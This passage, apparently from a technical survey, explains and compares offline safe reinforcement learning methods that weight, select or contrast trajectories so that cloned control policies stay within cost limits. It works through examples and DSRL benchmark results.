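so a step with a weight of 3 is three times as common in the imaginary dataset as in the real one. Nobody has to collect $D_w$, because any choice of weights defines one. Its average reward per step is the average of w(s,a)r(s,a) over the real data, which gives the learner a way to compare weights.

Maximising that average alone would put all the weight on the most rewarding steps, such as the last few metres before a destination. No policy could produce such data, because a car has to get to those last metres first. The weights must therefore satisfy a *flow condition*, which requires the imaginary policy to enter each state as often as it leaves it. Hong and colleagues use the version without discounting, because the discounted version requires knowing how often episodes start in each state.

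A neural network cannot satisfy this condition exactly from limited data, so the method penalises violations:

$$\max_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[w(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \lambda_F\big(w(s') - w(s,a)\big)^2\Big] - \lambda_K D_{KL}(D_w\,\|\,D)$$

Here s′ is the next state, w(s′) is its weight, and $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_K$ set the strengths of the two penalties. The squared term pushes a step and the state it leads to towards the same weight, which spreads weight back from rewarding steps to the ones that made them possible. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the imaginary and real datasets, stops a few rare steps from taking most of the weight and sharply reducing the effective sample size.

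Training alternates between updating the weights once and updating the policy and its value functions once. The policy and value updates use the learner's usual losses, weighted by the current weights.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on 72 imbalanced datasets from simulated locomotion tasks. They mixed trajectories from a random policy with trajectories from a medium or expert policy, which made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the mix. Across four environments, this gave 32 datasets whose trajectories started from similar states and 32 with diverse starting states. The other eight were versions with 50,000 steps each, a twentieth of the usual size.

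Density-ratio weighting beat uniform sampling on the datasets with similar starting points, but by itself it did not beat a simpler method that samples trajectories according to their returns. On the datasets with diverse starting points, it beat every alternative tested. Hong and colleagues explain that a poor policy can earn a high return if it happens to start near the goal, so favouring high-return trajectories partly selects for lucky starts. Weighting whole safe trajectories could have the same problem in DSRL's Goal, Button and Push tasks, where a careless policy can stay safe if the layout happens to be favourable.

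Because the method ignores cost, its objective would favour the unsafe steps in a tempting dataset, where those steps earn the most reward.

### Weights from return and cost

Bai and colleagues include both quantities in a weight for each whole trajectory:

$$W_\tau = \exp(\alpha R(\tau))\cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(\gamma\,(c_{\lim} - C(\tau))\big)$$

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. The constants α and γ set how sensitive the weight is to return and to cost, respectively, and $c_{\lim}$ is a reference cost. The weight changes gradually, unlike a safe or unsafe label, so a trajectory with a cost just above $c_{\lim}$ gets almost the same weight as one just below it.

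Suppose γ is 0.1, $c_{\lim}$ is 20, and the 20 safe trajectories each have a cost of 0 and the 980 unsafe ones a cost of 60. The sigmoid gives 0.881 for a safe trajectory and 0.018 for an unsafe one. Their ratio is 49, so if all returns are equal, the two groups have almost the same total weight.

Now suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, and that the safe trajectories earn 0.4 and the unsafe ones 0.8. The return factor then works against the cost factor:

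| α | Weight of a safe trajectory relative to an unsafe one | Safe share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 18 | 27% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8% |

At α = 10, safe trajectories have a smaller share than they would without weighting. Raising γ can compensate. With α = 5, doubling γ to 0.2 brings the safe share to 89% but reduces the effective sample size to about 25, close to that of BC-Safe.

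The formula also sets no hard limit on cost. Well above $c_{\lim}$, the weight is approximately exp(αR − γ(C − $c_{\lim}$)), so an extra return of γ/α offsets one extra unit of cost. With α = 5 and γ = 0.1, a trajectory with a return of 0.6 and a cost of 60 gets about the same weight as one with a return of 0.8 and a cost of 70.

Bai and colleagues use these weights in RCDT, which gives its policy return and cost targets. They also tested RCDT without the weights on three velocity tasks, leaving everything else unchanged. Normalised cost rose from 0.46 to 0.76 on Swimmer, from 0.45 to 0.78 on Hopper and from 0.01 to 0.04 on Walker2d, while return fell by 0.01 on each. The weights seem to have reduced cost without lowering return. But both versions were safe on all three tasks, as was a simpler policy without any of RCDT's additions, so the test does not show whether the weights can make an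 unsafe policy safe.

### Oversampling the best returns at each cost level

A sampling rule can avoid trading return against cost by comparing only data with similar costs. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for single steps. It labels each step with the reward and cost that follow it in the trajectory, then selects the steps whose future reward is in the top q% at each level of future cost. During training, the learner samples from this selection with probability ε and from the full dataset otherwise.

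If q is 10 and ε is 0.5, for example, the learner draws a selected step 11 times as often as an unselected one. Being reckless no longer helps a step from a fast drive get selected, because the step is compared only with steps that have the same future cost.

The rule addresses a surplus of steps with very little future reward and very little future cost. Liu and colleagues found that most steps in their data were of this kind, so a policy trained on uniform samples would learn mainly timid behaviour. Some of this surplus is likely even when most trajectories are unsafe, since future reward and future cost both shrink towards zero as an episode ends.

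This oversampling rule selects the same percentage of steps at every cost level, so it leaves the distribution of future costs unchanged and does not correct an unsafe majority. If 2% of steps have a future cost below some value, they still make up about 2% of the draws. The full GAS method kept average costs within the limit on all 12 tasks under tight limits, but it has several other components. The main ablation tests remove some of those components but not the sampling rule, so the rule's contribution is unclear.

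### When the data lack good safe trajectories

The weights that Yao and colleagues tested, which depend exponentially on return and cost, worked with full coverage but not on tempting data. Three invented kinds of driving show why:

| Kind of drive | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | 0.3 | 5 |
| Brisk and lawful | 0.6 | 15 |
| Reckless | 0.9 | 60 |

A policy that accurately clones a weighted dataset has the dataset's weighted average return and cost. If the dataset contains lawful, timid and reckless drives and κ is 20, the best mixture is 89% lawful and 11% reckless, with an average return of 0.63. A tempting dataset may lack the lawful drives, in which case the best mixture is 73% timid and 27% reckless, with an average return of only 0.46.

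That second policy satisfies κ on average, but much of its driving is reckless. Reweighting can move it towards either kind of driving but cannot produce lawful driving.

Learning density ratios under an explicit cost limit, as in COptiDICE (2022), does not reliably solve the problem either. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on four of Yao and colleagues' six tempting datasets, with normalised costs between 2.83 and 3.87, and was well within it on the other two.

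### Weighting single steps with exact costs

To test whether errors in cost estimates explain why weighting fails, Haroon and Fleming gave a step-weighting method exact costs. They used five velocity tasks at κ = 20 and four Goal tasks at κ = 25, all from DSRL.

Advantage-weighted regression begins with a value function that scores how safe each state is. It uses these scores to calculate each step's *advantage*, A, which is high if the step improves expected safety. It then trains a policy to imitate the data, weighting each step by exp(A/β), up to a maximum. A smaller β makes the weights more uneven.

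Haroon and Fleming kept this procedure fixed and changed the value function. One version used the exact cost of each step, and another used the exact discounted cost of the rest of the trajectory. They compared these with a value function that a neural network had learned from judgments about which of two short clips was safer. The table gives average episode costs:

| Task | κ | Clone of all data | Exact step cost | Exact future cost | Learned value |
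|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 | 235 | 297 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 10 | 24 | 50 | 7 |
| Ant | 20 | 175 | 169 | 251 | 0 |
| Hopper | 20 | 131 | 85 | 64 | 18 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 19 | 56 | 1 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 19.4 | 14.0 |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 29.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 36.9 | 35.0 | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 76.6 | 83.7 | 73.6 | 50.0 |

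Policies trained with weights from exact step costs met the cost limit on two of the nine tasks, and those trained with weights from exact future costs met it on one. Cloning all the data without weights met it on two. BC-Safe met it on eight, so most of the datasets contained enough safe behaviour to copy.

The learned value was safe on seven tasks, but with some loss of performance. Its reward was 544 on HalfCheetah and 76 on Hopper, compared with 2,596 and 993 for the plain clone. Haroon and Fleming attribute its lower costs to the fact that it also flags states near a violation, while the exact step cost flags only the violation itself. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the exact future cost also counts later violations, and it did no better.

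Scoring actions as well as states helped. When Haroon and Fleming trained a value function on exact future costs and used a learned model to predict where each action would lead, the policy met the limit on five tasks but still failed on three of the four Goal tasks.

Haroon and Fleming also applied step weights on top of BC-Safe, which made it unsafe on five of the seven tasks where the unweighted policy was safe in this test. Unsafe training trajectories cannot be the cause, because BC-Safe trains only on safe ones. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and that weighting each step separately breaks up the sequence. A smaller effective sample size may also have contributed.

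Their mathematical example is a corridor with a safe and a risky action at each step. A risky action costs 1, κ is 0, and the state records only how many steps have passed. In their simulation, 20% of the trajectories come from an expert who always acts safely. The rest come from a driver who acts safely 70% of the time, which makes 76% of all recorded actions safe. If each safe action has W times the weight of a risky one, the clone acts safely with probability

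$$p' = \frac{0.76\,W}{0.76\,W + 0.24}$$

at every step. It cannot tell whether it is continuing an expert's drive, so it chooses afresh each time:

| Steps | Chance of no violation, W = 1 | Chance of no violation, W = 20 | W needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 85% | 61 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 21% | 616 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 6,156 |

The necessary weight grows in proportion to the length of the corridor, so any fixed maximum weight fails once the corridor is long enough. Cloning only the violation-free trajectories works at any length, since every action in them is safe. Giving whole expert trajectories more weight without removing the others is not enough, because even when the expert trajectories have 95% of the total weight, the cloned policy still takes the risky action 1.5% of the time.

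However, the corridor is stricter than the benchmark because it allows no violations. Over 1,000 steps, W = 20 gives an average cost of about 15.5, which would satisfy a limit of 20. Another part of the proof is closer to the experiment. In the corridor, both actions lead to the same next state, so a value function that scores only states gives them equal weight and has no effect on the clone. Real states reflect some consequences of earlier actions, such as a robot's speed and position, so step weights could still help.

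They did work on PointGoal1. Haroon and Fleming had predicted that no setting of β or the maximum weight would bring the learned value's policy within the limit on PointGoal1, CarGoal2 or PointGoal2. But as they reduced β on PointGoal1, cost fell below the limit of 25:

| β | Reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.53 | 30.53 |
| 0.3 | 14.31 | 22.05 |
| 0.1 | 10.80 | 16.40 |

At β = 0.3, the policy achieved a higher reward than BC-Safe (reward 10.44, cost 12.60), although the two results come from different training setups. If the goal is to maximise reward while keeping cost within κ, step weighting was the better choice on this task. The prediction held on the other two tasks, where the lowest costs in the same series of tests were 29.0 on CarGoal2 and 41.8 on PointGoal2.

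## Selecting safe trajectories for training

Reweighting reduces the influence of unsafe trajectories, while selection removes them from the training data. The simplest selection method, BC-Safe, usually produces a safe policy, but it requires a cost label for every trajectory, and the policy can still exceed the cost limit. Certified safety curation, a newer method, requires far fewer cost labels and provides a statistical guarantee about the selected data, but it can't provide this guarantee when safe trajectories are very scarce.

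### What BC-Safe keeps and discards

BC-Safe keeps safe but timid drives and discards the harmless steps of unsafe ones. Both choices tend to lower reward. Liu and colleagues compared BC-Safe with BC-All on 23 representative DSRL tasks, averaging over three cost limits. BC-Safe was safe on 19 tasks and BC-All on six. In the averages below, rewards of 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest returns recorded for a task:

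| Simulator | BC-All reward | BC-All normalised cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (15 tasks) | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (5 tasks) | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (3 tasks) | 0.49 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

BC-Safe's high average cost on MetaDrive comes from one task, where its normalised cost was 3.25, compared with at most 0.21 on the other two tasks. Most trajectories in the MetaDrive datasets are safe at looser cost limits, so a shortage of safe trajectories is not the obvious cause.

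### Why a clone of safe data can be unsafe

In tests by Haroon and Fleming, BC-Safe exceeded the limit on three of 20 tasks, although it was trained only on safe trajectories. They attribute the smaller violations to training trajectories close to the limit and the larger ones to cloning errors.

BC-Safe accepts trajectories with costs up to κ, which can leave little margin for error. If the safe drives have an average cost of 23 and κ is 25, imitation errors that add three violations per drive make the policy unsafe. If their average cost is 8, the policy could add 15 violations per drive and stay within the limit.

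A standard bound shows how cloning errors can build up:

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_S) + 2T^2 c_{\max}\,\epsilon$$

$J_c(\pi)$ is the clone's expected cost, $J_c(\pi_S)$ is the expected cost of the policy behind the selected data, $T$ is the number of steps, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. The error $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation distance between the two policies' actions. $T$ is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and affect every later step. With 1,000 steps and a maximum cost of 1, an error of 0.00001 allows 20 extra violations in the worst case. Haroon and Fleming call the bound far too loose to certify a policy.

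A cloned policy can have a much higher cost than the data it was trained on. When Haroon and Fleming trained on the lowest-return trajectories from HalfCheetah, the data had an average cost of 39.9 and the clone had a cost of 109. They attribute this to incoherent behaviour in the low-return trajectories. Coherent trajectories can also produce an unsafe policy if they conflict with each other. For example, if half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs the average action heads straight for it.

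Selecting shorter clips keeps the harmless parts of unsafe trajectories, but it made BC-Safe less safe in Haroon and Fleming's tests. The version that cloned every safe clip met the limit on only two of 15 tasks, compared with 12 for ordinary BC-Safe. They argue that clips, like step weights, break up the sequences of actions that avoid hazards. Another likely reason is that a clip ending just before a crash has no cost, so the method counts it as safe and the clone learns how to approach the crash.

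### Scoring trajectories from comparisons

Certified safety curation, Haroon and Fleming's own method, also selects whole trajectories, but it does not need to know the cost of each one. It relies on a value function V like the one in their step-weighting experiment, learned from 1,000 judgments about which of two 30-step clips is safer. The model assumes that

$$P(A \text{ is safer than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

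where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the sums of V over the states in each clip. If the sums are 3 and 1, the model gives clip A an 88% chance of being the safer one. Training adjusts V to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible.

The judgments constrain only the sums, so they do not show which state in a clip was dangerous, and the value of any single state is unreliable. The method therefore scores a trajectory by the average of V over all its states, which lets many of the errors cancel. Across the 15 tasks, the rank correlation between this score and the true cost ranged from −0.55 to −0.93, where −1 is a perfect ranking. The comparisons do not involve κ, so the method can rank trajectories even if nearly all are unsafe.

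Haroon and Fleming computed the answers from the benchmark's exact costs instead of collecting human judgments, and drew the clips from the quarter of trajectories with the lowest costs and the quarter with the highest. Someone without cost labels could not choose pairs this way, so the method might do worse in practice.

### Testing the threshold

The method next decides how many of the highest-scoring trajectories to keep. It draws 200 trajectories at random from the whole dataset and obtains a safe or unsafe label for each. It then tests the top 15% of scores, the top 20%, and so on up to the top 70%, checking each time whether the labels give strong evidence that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.

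With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{the method certifies a selection whose unsafe share exceeds } \alpha) \le \delta$$

Running several tests in a row does not weaken the guarantee. The method can certify a selection that is more than 25% unsafe only if the first such selection in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

A binomial approximation shows how demanding each test is. About 30 of the 200 labeled trajectories should fall in the top 15%. If exactly a quarter of that selection were unsafe, 7.5 of the 30 would be unsafe on average. The chance of seeing k or fewer would be

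$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{30}{i}\, 0.25^{i}\, 0.75^{30-i}$$

This probability is 3.7% for k = 3, 9.8% for k = 4 and 20.3% for k = 5. The test requires it to be at most 10%, so no more than four of the 30 trajectories may be unsafe. The actual test uses the hypergeometric distribution because the trajectories are drawn without replacement from a finite dataset.

The guarantee covers only the training set, not the cost of the policy trained on it. It limits the chance that a draw produces a false certificate to 10%, which does not mean that 90% of certificates are correct. Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw thousands of times. On PointGoal2, about 5% of the draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong, which is still within the 10% limit. When certificates are rare, most of them may come from draws that happened to miss the unsafe trajectories.

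### The limit under severe imbalance

The method's settings imply a minimum fraction of safe trajectories in the dataset, even if the score ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. If the safe fraction s is below 15%, the top 15% then contains all the safe trajectories, and its unsafe share is 1 − s/0.15. This share is at most 25% only if s is at least 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. Selecting more than the top 15% would not help, because it would add only unsafe trajectories.

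The table gives the chance of a certificate if exactly 30 labeled trajectories fall in the top 15%:

| Safe fraction | Unsafe share of the top 15% | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | almost 0 |
| 9% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 11.25% | 25% | 10% |
| 12.75% | 15% | 52% |
| 13.5% | 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% |

Below 11.25%, any certificate would be false.

Haroon and Fleming's results fit this calculation. At κ = 10, BallRun, BallCircle and CarCircle are only 9% to 11% safe, and the method certified none of them in any of five runs. CarCircle, at 11.4%, is just above the minimum, but even a perfect score would give it only about a 12% chance of certification. The method also never certified Hopper, which is about 11% safe at κ = 20.

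Starting with a smaller selection would require more labels. If 2% of a large dataset is safe, about four of the 200 labeled trajectories fall in the top 2%. Even if all four are safe, a selection that is 25% unsafe would produce the same result 32% of the time, so the selection fails the test. To pass, it would need to contain at least nine labeled trajectories, all safe, which means labeling about 450 in total. Haroon and Fleming start at 15% for this reason and because the most extreme scores are unreliable.

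Allowing 40% of the selection to be unsafe lowers the minimum safe fraction to 9%. BallRun is right at that minimum, and its certification rate rose only to 6%.

If no selection passes, the method estimates a lower bound on the safe fraction from the 200 labels. It then keeps that fraction of the trajectories, taking the highest-scoring ones and never fewer than 50, and marks the selection as uncertified. The resulting policies can still be safe. On BallRun, BallCircle and CarCircle, their average costs were 7.0, 0.2 and 2.9, against a limit of 10. They earned more reward than BC-Safe on BallRun but about 30% less on the other two.

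### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming ran their main comparison on 15 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five training runs each. Certified safety curation met the limit on 12, the same 12 as BC-Safe. Four of the 12 had certified selections, and the other eight used the uncertified fallback. The table shows the four certified tasks, the three failures and Hopper:

| Task | κ | Certified | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost | Curated reward | Curated cost |
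|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | yes | 2,170 | 3 | 2,124 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 20 | yes | 2,700 | 5 | 2,661 | 1 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | yes | 10.1 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | yes | 10.4 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Hopper | 20 | no | 365 | 18 | 998 | 3 |
| Swimmer | 20 | no | 119 | 37 | 116 | 59 |
| PointButton2 | 25 | no | 6.0 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | no | 36.8 | 44.2 | 35.8 | 87.2 |

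The number of certified tasks depends partly on which 200 trajectories the method labels. In repeated draws, it certified PointGoal1 65% of the time, Walker2d 49%, CarGoal1 33% and HalfCheetah 24%.

On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, even a policy cloned from the truly safe trajectories exceeded the cost limit of 25. Haroon and Fleming conclude that no selection works on these datasets, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they trained a classifier directly on 100 safe or unsafe labels and cloned the trajectories it ranked highest, the average costs were within the limit, at 24.5 on PointButton2 and 21.5 on PointCircle2. The results were erratic, and using 200 labels pushed both costs back over the limit. A safe selection may therefore exist but be hard to find reliably.

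A policy can be unsafe even when most of its training data is safe. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well below the 25% target, but the cloned policy had almost three times the permitted cost. Using the same scores to select more trajectories lowered the cost to 15. Haroon and Fleming think the smaller selection left out data that the policy needed. Results on Swimmer also varied widely between training runs, so the size of the selection may not be the only reason for the difference.

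PointCircle1 counts as safe because the average cost of its five policies is below the limit of 25, but only three of the policies were safe. Those three had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. The size of the selected set and the share of it that was unsafe were of little use in predicting which runs would fail. Identifying the unsafe policies required running them, which may not be possible in an offline setting.

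The clip comparisons seem to add little safety. A classifier trained on 200 labels met the limit on 11 of the 15 tasks, one fewer than the full method. The main advantage of the comparisons is that they leave all 200 labels free for testing the selection, but this advantage is modest. When Haroon and Fleming trained the classifier on 100 labels and tested its selection on the other 100, its selections received certificates about as often as the full method's.

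### Training other learners on selected data

A selected dataset can also train methods other than behaviour cloning. Haroon and Fleming tried this with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a neural network that chooses actions to match given return and cost targets. They used three certified selections for each of the four certified tasks and trained CDT three times on each. All 36 policies were safe. The table compares CDT trained on all the data with CDT and a plain clone trained on certified data, using one selection per task for CDT:

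| Task | κ | CDT, all data: reward / cost | CDT, certified data: reward / cost | Clone, certified data: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2,756 / 5 | 2,048 / 1 | 2,104 / 3 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 2,712 / 1 | 2,686 / 3 | 2,652 / 2 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 26.1 / 36.9 | 7.5 / 6.8 | 8.5 / 8.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 20.2 / 36.8 | 5.2 / 5.4 | 7.5 / 8.8 |

CDT was already safe on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so only the 18 runs on the two Goal tasks show that selection can make it safe. On those tasks, CDT lost about three quarters of its reward and earned less than the clone. Haroon and Fleming had to turn off CDT's data augmentation for the certified selections, but this does not explain the improvement in safety, because CDT's costs on the full data were even higher without augmentation, at 52.1 and 47.0.

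CDT needs data with a smaller share of unsafe trajectories than behaviour cloning does. When Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40% of the selected trajectories to be unsafe, CDT learned a safe policy from 14 of 24 selections, and behaviour cloning did so from 22. On CarGoal1, CDT's cost rose from 17.5 to 36.2 as the unsafe share of the selection went from 29% to 36%. They explain that behaviour cloning imitates typical behaviour, while CDT is directed towards high returns and so tends to imitate the high-return unsafe trajectories that remain.

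Some learners can produce unsafe policies even when trained on selected trajectories. On CarRun, a policy cloned from all the data was safe at κ = 10, but CDT was not. When CDT was trained on a selection that was only 5% unsafe, one of its three policies still had a cost of 11.1. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), which learns a policy directly from clip comparisons, was safe in 28 of the 36 runs on certified selections. All eight failures were on Walker2d, where the certified selections were about a fifth of the size of the dataset, which may have been too little data for CPL.

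Selection can also be combined with a change to the cost targets. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose B2R, which keeps only the safe trajectories and trains a transformer on them. A model of this kind normally receives the remaining cost of the recorded trajectory, $\hat{C}_t$, as its target at each step t. If someone then asks for a total cost of κ, the model relies mainly on trajectories whose cost was close to κ, and there may be few of these. B2R replaces the target with

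$$\hat{C}'_t = \hat{C}_t + (\kappa - C(\tau))$$

If κ is 20 and a drive has a cost of 5, the target now starts at 20 instead of 5 and ends at 15 instead of 0. Every safe trajectory, including those with costs well below κ, becomes an example of how to act when the limit is κ. Su and colleagues show the benefit in a simplified driving task that penalises speeds above 10. A model trained only on drives at a speed of 10 repeatedly overcorrected and broke the limit, while B2R kept a safe margin.

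B2R was safe on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its average reward was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for BC-Safe, at almost the same normalised cost (0.73 and 0.75). It stayed within the cost limit on Swimmer and PointButton2, where BC-Safe slightly exceeded it. On CarCircle1, both methods were unsafe, with normalised costs of 2.14 for B2R and 1.38 for BC-Safe. B2R also differs from BC-Safe in its network and its use of return targets, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the new cost targets. Because B2R discards every unsafe trajectory, it would have only 20 trajectories to learn from in a dataset with 20 safe ones.

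## Learning from unsafe trajectories as negative examples

Selection discards every unsafe trajectory, which can be most of the dataset. Other methods use the unsafe trajectories to teach the policy what to avoid. This can lower costs, but the policy still needs some good safe behaviour to imitate. Unsafe examples are also less informative when the data they are compared with are mostly unsafe.

### What unsafe trajectories can add

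Suppose a dataset has 20 safe drivers and 980 unsafe ones, who all use the same lane on the straight before a corner. All 20 safe drivers brake at the corner, but only 98 of the unsafe drivers do, and those 98 crash somewhere else. A learner that sees only the safe drives cannot tell whether the lane or the braking matters. Comparing them with the unsafe drives shows that the braking does, because it is ten times as common among safe drivers, while the lane is equally common in both groups.

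The learner has to compare each action's rate in safe trajectories with its rate in unsafe ones. Of the 118 recorded cases of braking, 83% come from unsafe trajectories, so a learner that avoided every action found mainly in unsafe trajectories would avoid braking.

The simplest way to learn from both safe and unsafe trajectories is to raise log π(a|s) for actions in the safe ones and lower it for actions in the unsafe ones. This is unstable because the logarithm has no lower bound. Cutting an unsafe action's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so training can keep improving the objective without making the policy any safer.

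### Classifying trajectories with the policy

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) introduces TraC, a method that avoids this problem and needs only the total return and cost of each trajectory. Its desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest returns, the top quarter or the top half depending on the simulator. Its undesirable set contains every unsafe trajectory and, in Safety-Gymnasium, the lower-return half of the safe ones.

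TraC then trains the policy to act as a classifier. Each trajectory's score is

$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a clone of the whole dataset, α scales the score and γ discounts later steps. The score is positive if, overall, the new policy is more likely than the clone to take the recorded actions. The sigmoid function σ turns the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable, and training minimises

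$$-\sum_{\text{desirable}} \lambda_d\, w_\tau \log \sigma(\psi(\tau)) \;-\sum_{\text{undesirable}} \lambda_u\, w_\tau \log\big(1-\sigma(\psi(\tau))\big)$$

The weight $w_\tau$ is 1 for every unsafe trajectory and increases with return for desirable ones. An undesirable trajectory influences training in proportion to σ(ψ), which is 0.5 when the policy matches the clone and about 0.05 when ψ reaches −3. An undesirable trajectory therefore has little further effect once the policy avoids it.

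The constants $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_u$ correct for the sizes of the two sets. Gong and colleagues set η, the ratio of the desirable set's total weight to the undesirable set's, to 0.25 or 0.5. If 20 of 1,000 trajectories are safe and TraC keeps the better half, it has 10 desirable trajectories and 980 undesirable ones. With η = 0.25, each desirable trajectory gets 24.5 times the weight of an undesirable one. Adding unsafe trajectories does not reduce the desirable set's share of the total weight, but the policy still has only 10 desirable trajectories to imitate.

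Gong and colleagues tested what each set contributes by training on one set at a time in three tasks. Training on undesirable trajectories alone gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because many of the ways to avoid a recorded mistake are just as bad as the mistake. Training on desirable trajectories alone gave high rewards and fairly low costs. Using both sets worked best.

They also compared TraC with BC-Safe on all 38 DSRL tasks, averaging over three cost limits:

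| Simulator | BC-Safe: safe tasks | BC-Safe: reward / normalised cost | TraC: safe tasks | TraC: reward / normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 17 of 21 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 17 of 21 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 6 of 8 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 8 of 8 | 0.61 / 0.55 |
| MetaDrive | 8 of 9 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 9 of 9 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

The biggest improvement in reward is on MetaDrive, where most trajectories are safe at looser limits. TraC imitates only the top quarter of safe trajectories there, so its choice of high-return examples may explain much of the gain. BallRun is a better test of learning from mostly unsafe trajectories. TraC and BC-Safe both had a reward of 0.27 on it, but TraC's normalised cost was 0.49, compared with 1.46 for BC-Safe. TraC did worse on two velocity tasks, with a normalised cost of 2.50 on HalfCheetah, compared with 0.54 for BC-Safe, and 3.21 on Swimmer,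 compared with 1.07.

TraC also depends on pretraining its policy with behaviour cloning on the dataset. Without this pretraining, its average reward on Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and its normalised cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71.

### Learning from unsafe examples without step costs

Some methods receive no rewards or costs at all. They have a small set of trajectories that someone has identified as unsafe and a larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method for this setting. It treats the unlabelled data as a mixture,

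$$d_U = p\,d_S + (1-p)\,d_N$$

where $d_U$, $d_S$ and $d_N$ are the distributions of state-action pairs in the unlabelled, safe and unsafe data, and p is the safe share. A classifier trained to tell the unsafe examples from the unlabelled data provides an estimate of $d_N/d_U$. Rearranging the mixture then gives the density ratio that SafeDICE needs:

$$\frac{d_S}{d_U} = \frac{1-(1-p)\,d_N/d_U}{p}$$

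SafeDICE uses this ratio to weight the unlabelled steps and clones the weighted data.

Dividing by p makes the formula sensitive to classifier error when safe data are scarce. Suppose the true value of $d_N/d_U$ is 1 and the classifier estimates 1.01. If half the data are safe, the result falls from 1 to 0.99. If 2% are safe, it falls to 0.51, and an estimate of 1.02 would bring it almost to zero. When nearly all the unlabelled data are unsafe, the classifier also has to detect a very small difference between them and the unsafe examples.

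Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, instead learn a cost for each step through *multiple-instance learning*, which infers the properties of single items from labels on groups of them. SafeMIL draws one group, or bag, of K trajectories from the unsafe examples and another from the unlabelled data. A bag's score is its average predicted cost:

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat{c}(s_t,a_t)$$

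SafeMIL adjusts the predicted step cost $\hat{c}$ during training so that the unsafe bag scores higher than the unlabelled one. It then clones the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost. In practice, each bag contains 128 segments of five or ten steps.

The argument for large bags is that an unlabelled bag of K trajectories contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 2%, this probability is 2% for a single trajectory and 92% for a bag of 128. SafeMIL's theorem gives the same probability that the unsafe bag has the higher cost, but it assumes that all unsafe trajectories have similar costs. If unsafe trajectories instead have an average cost of 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and safe ones have no cost, the expected cost is 60 for the unsafe bag and 58.8 for the unlabelled bag. The unsafe bag then has the higher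 cost only about 68% of the time.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks with 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled trajectories. The unsafe examples came from the most costly quarter of the data. The unlabelled set mixed such trajectories with others from the least costly quarter, and all had fairly high returns. The table shows how far each policy's average cost exceeded that of COptiDICE, which had access to the true rewards and costs:

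| Task | Clone of unlabelled data | SafeDICE | Pairwise comparisons | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| PointCircle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

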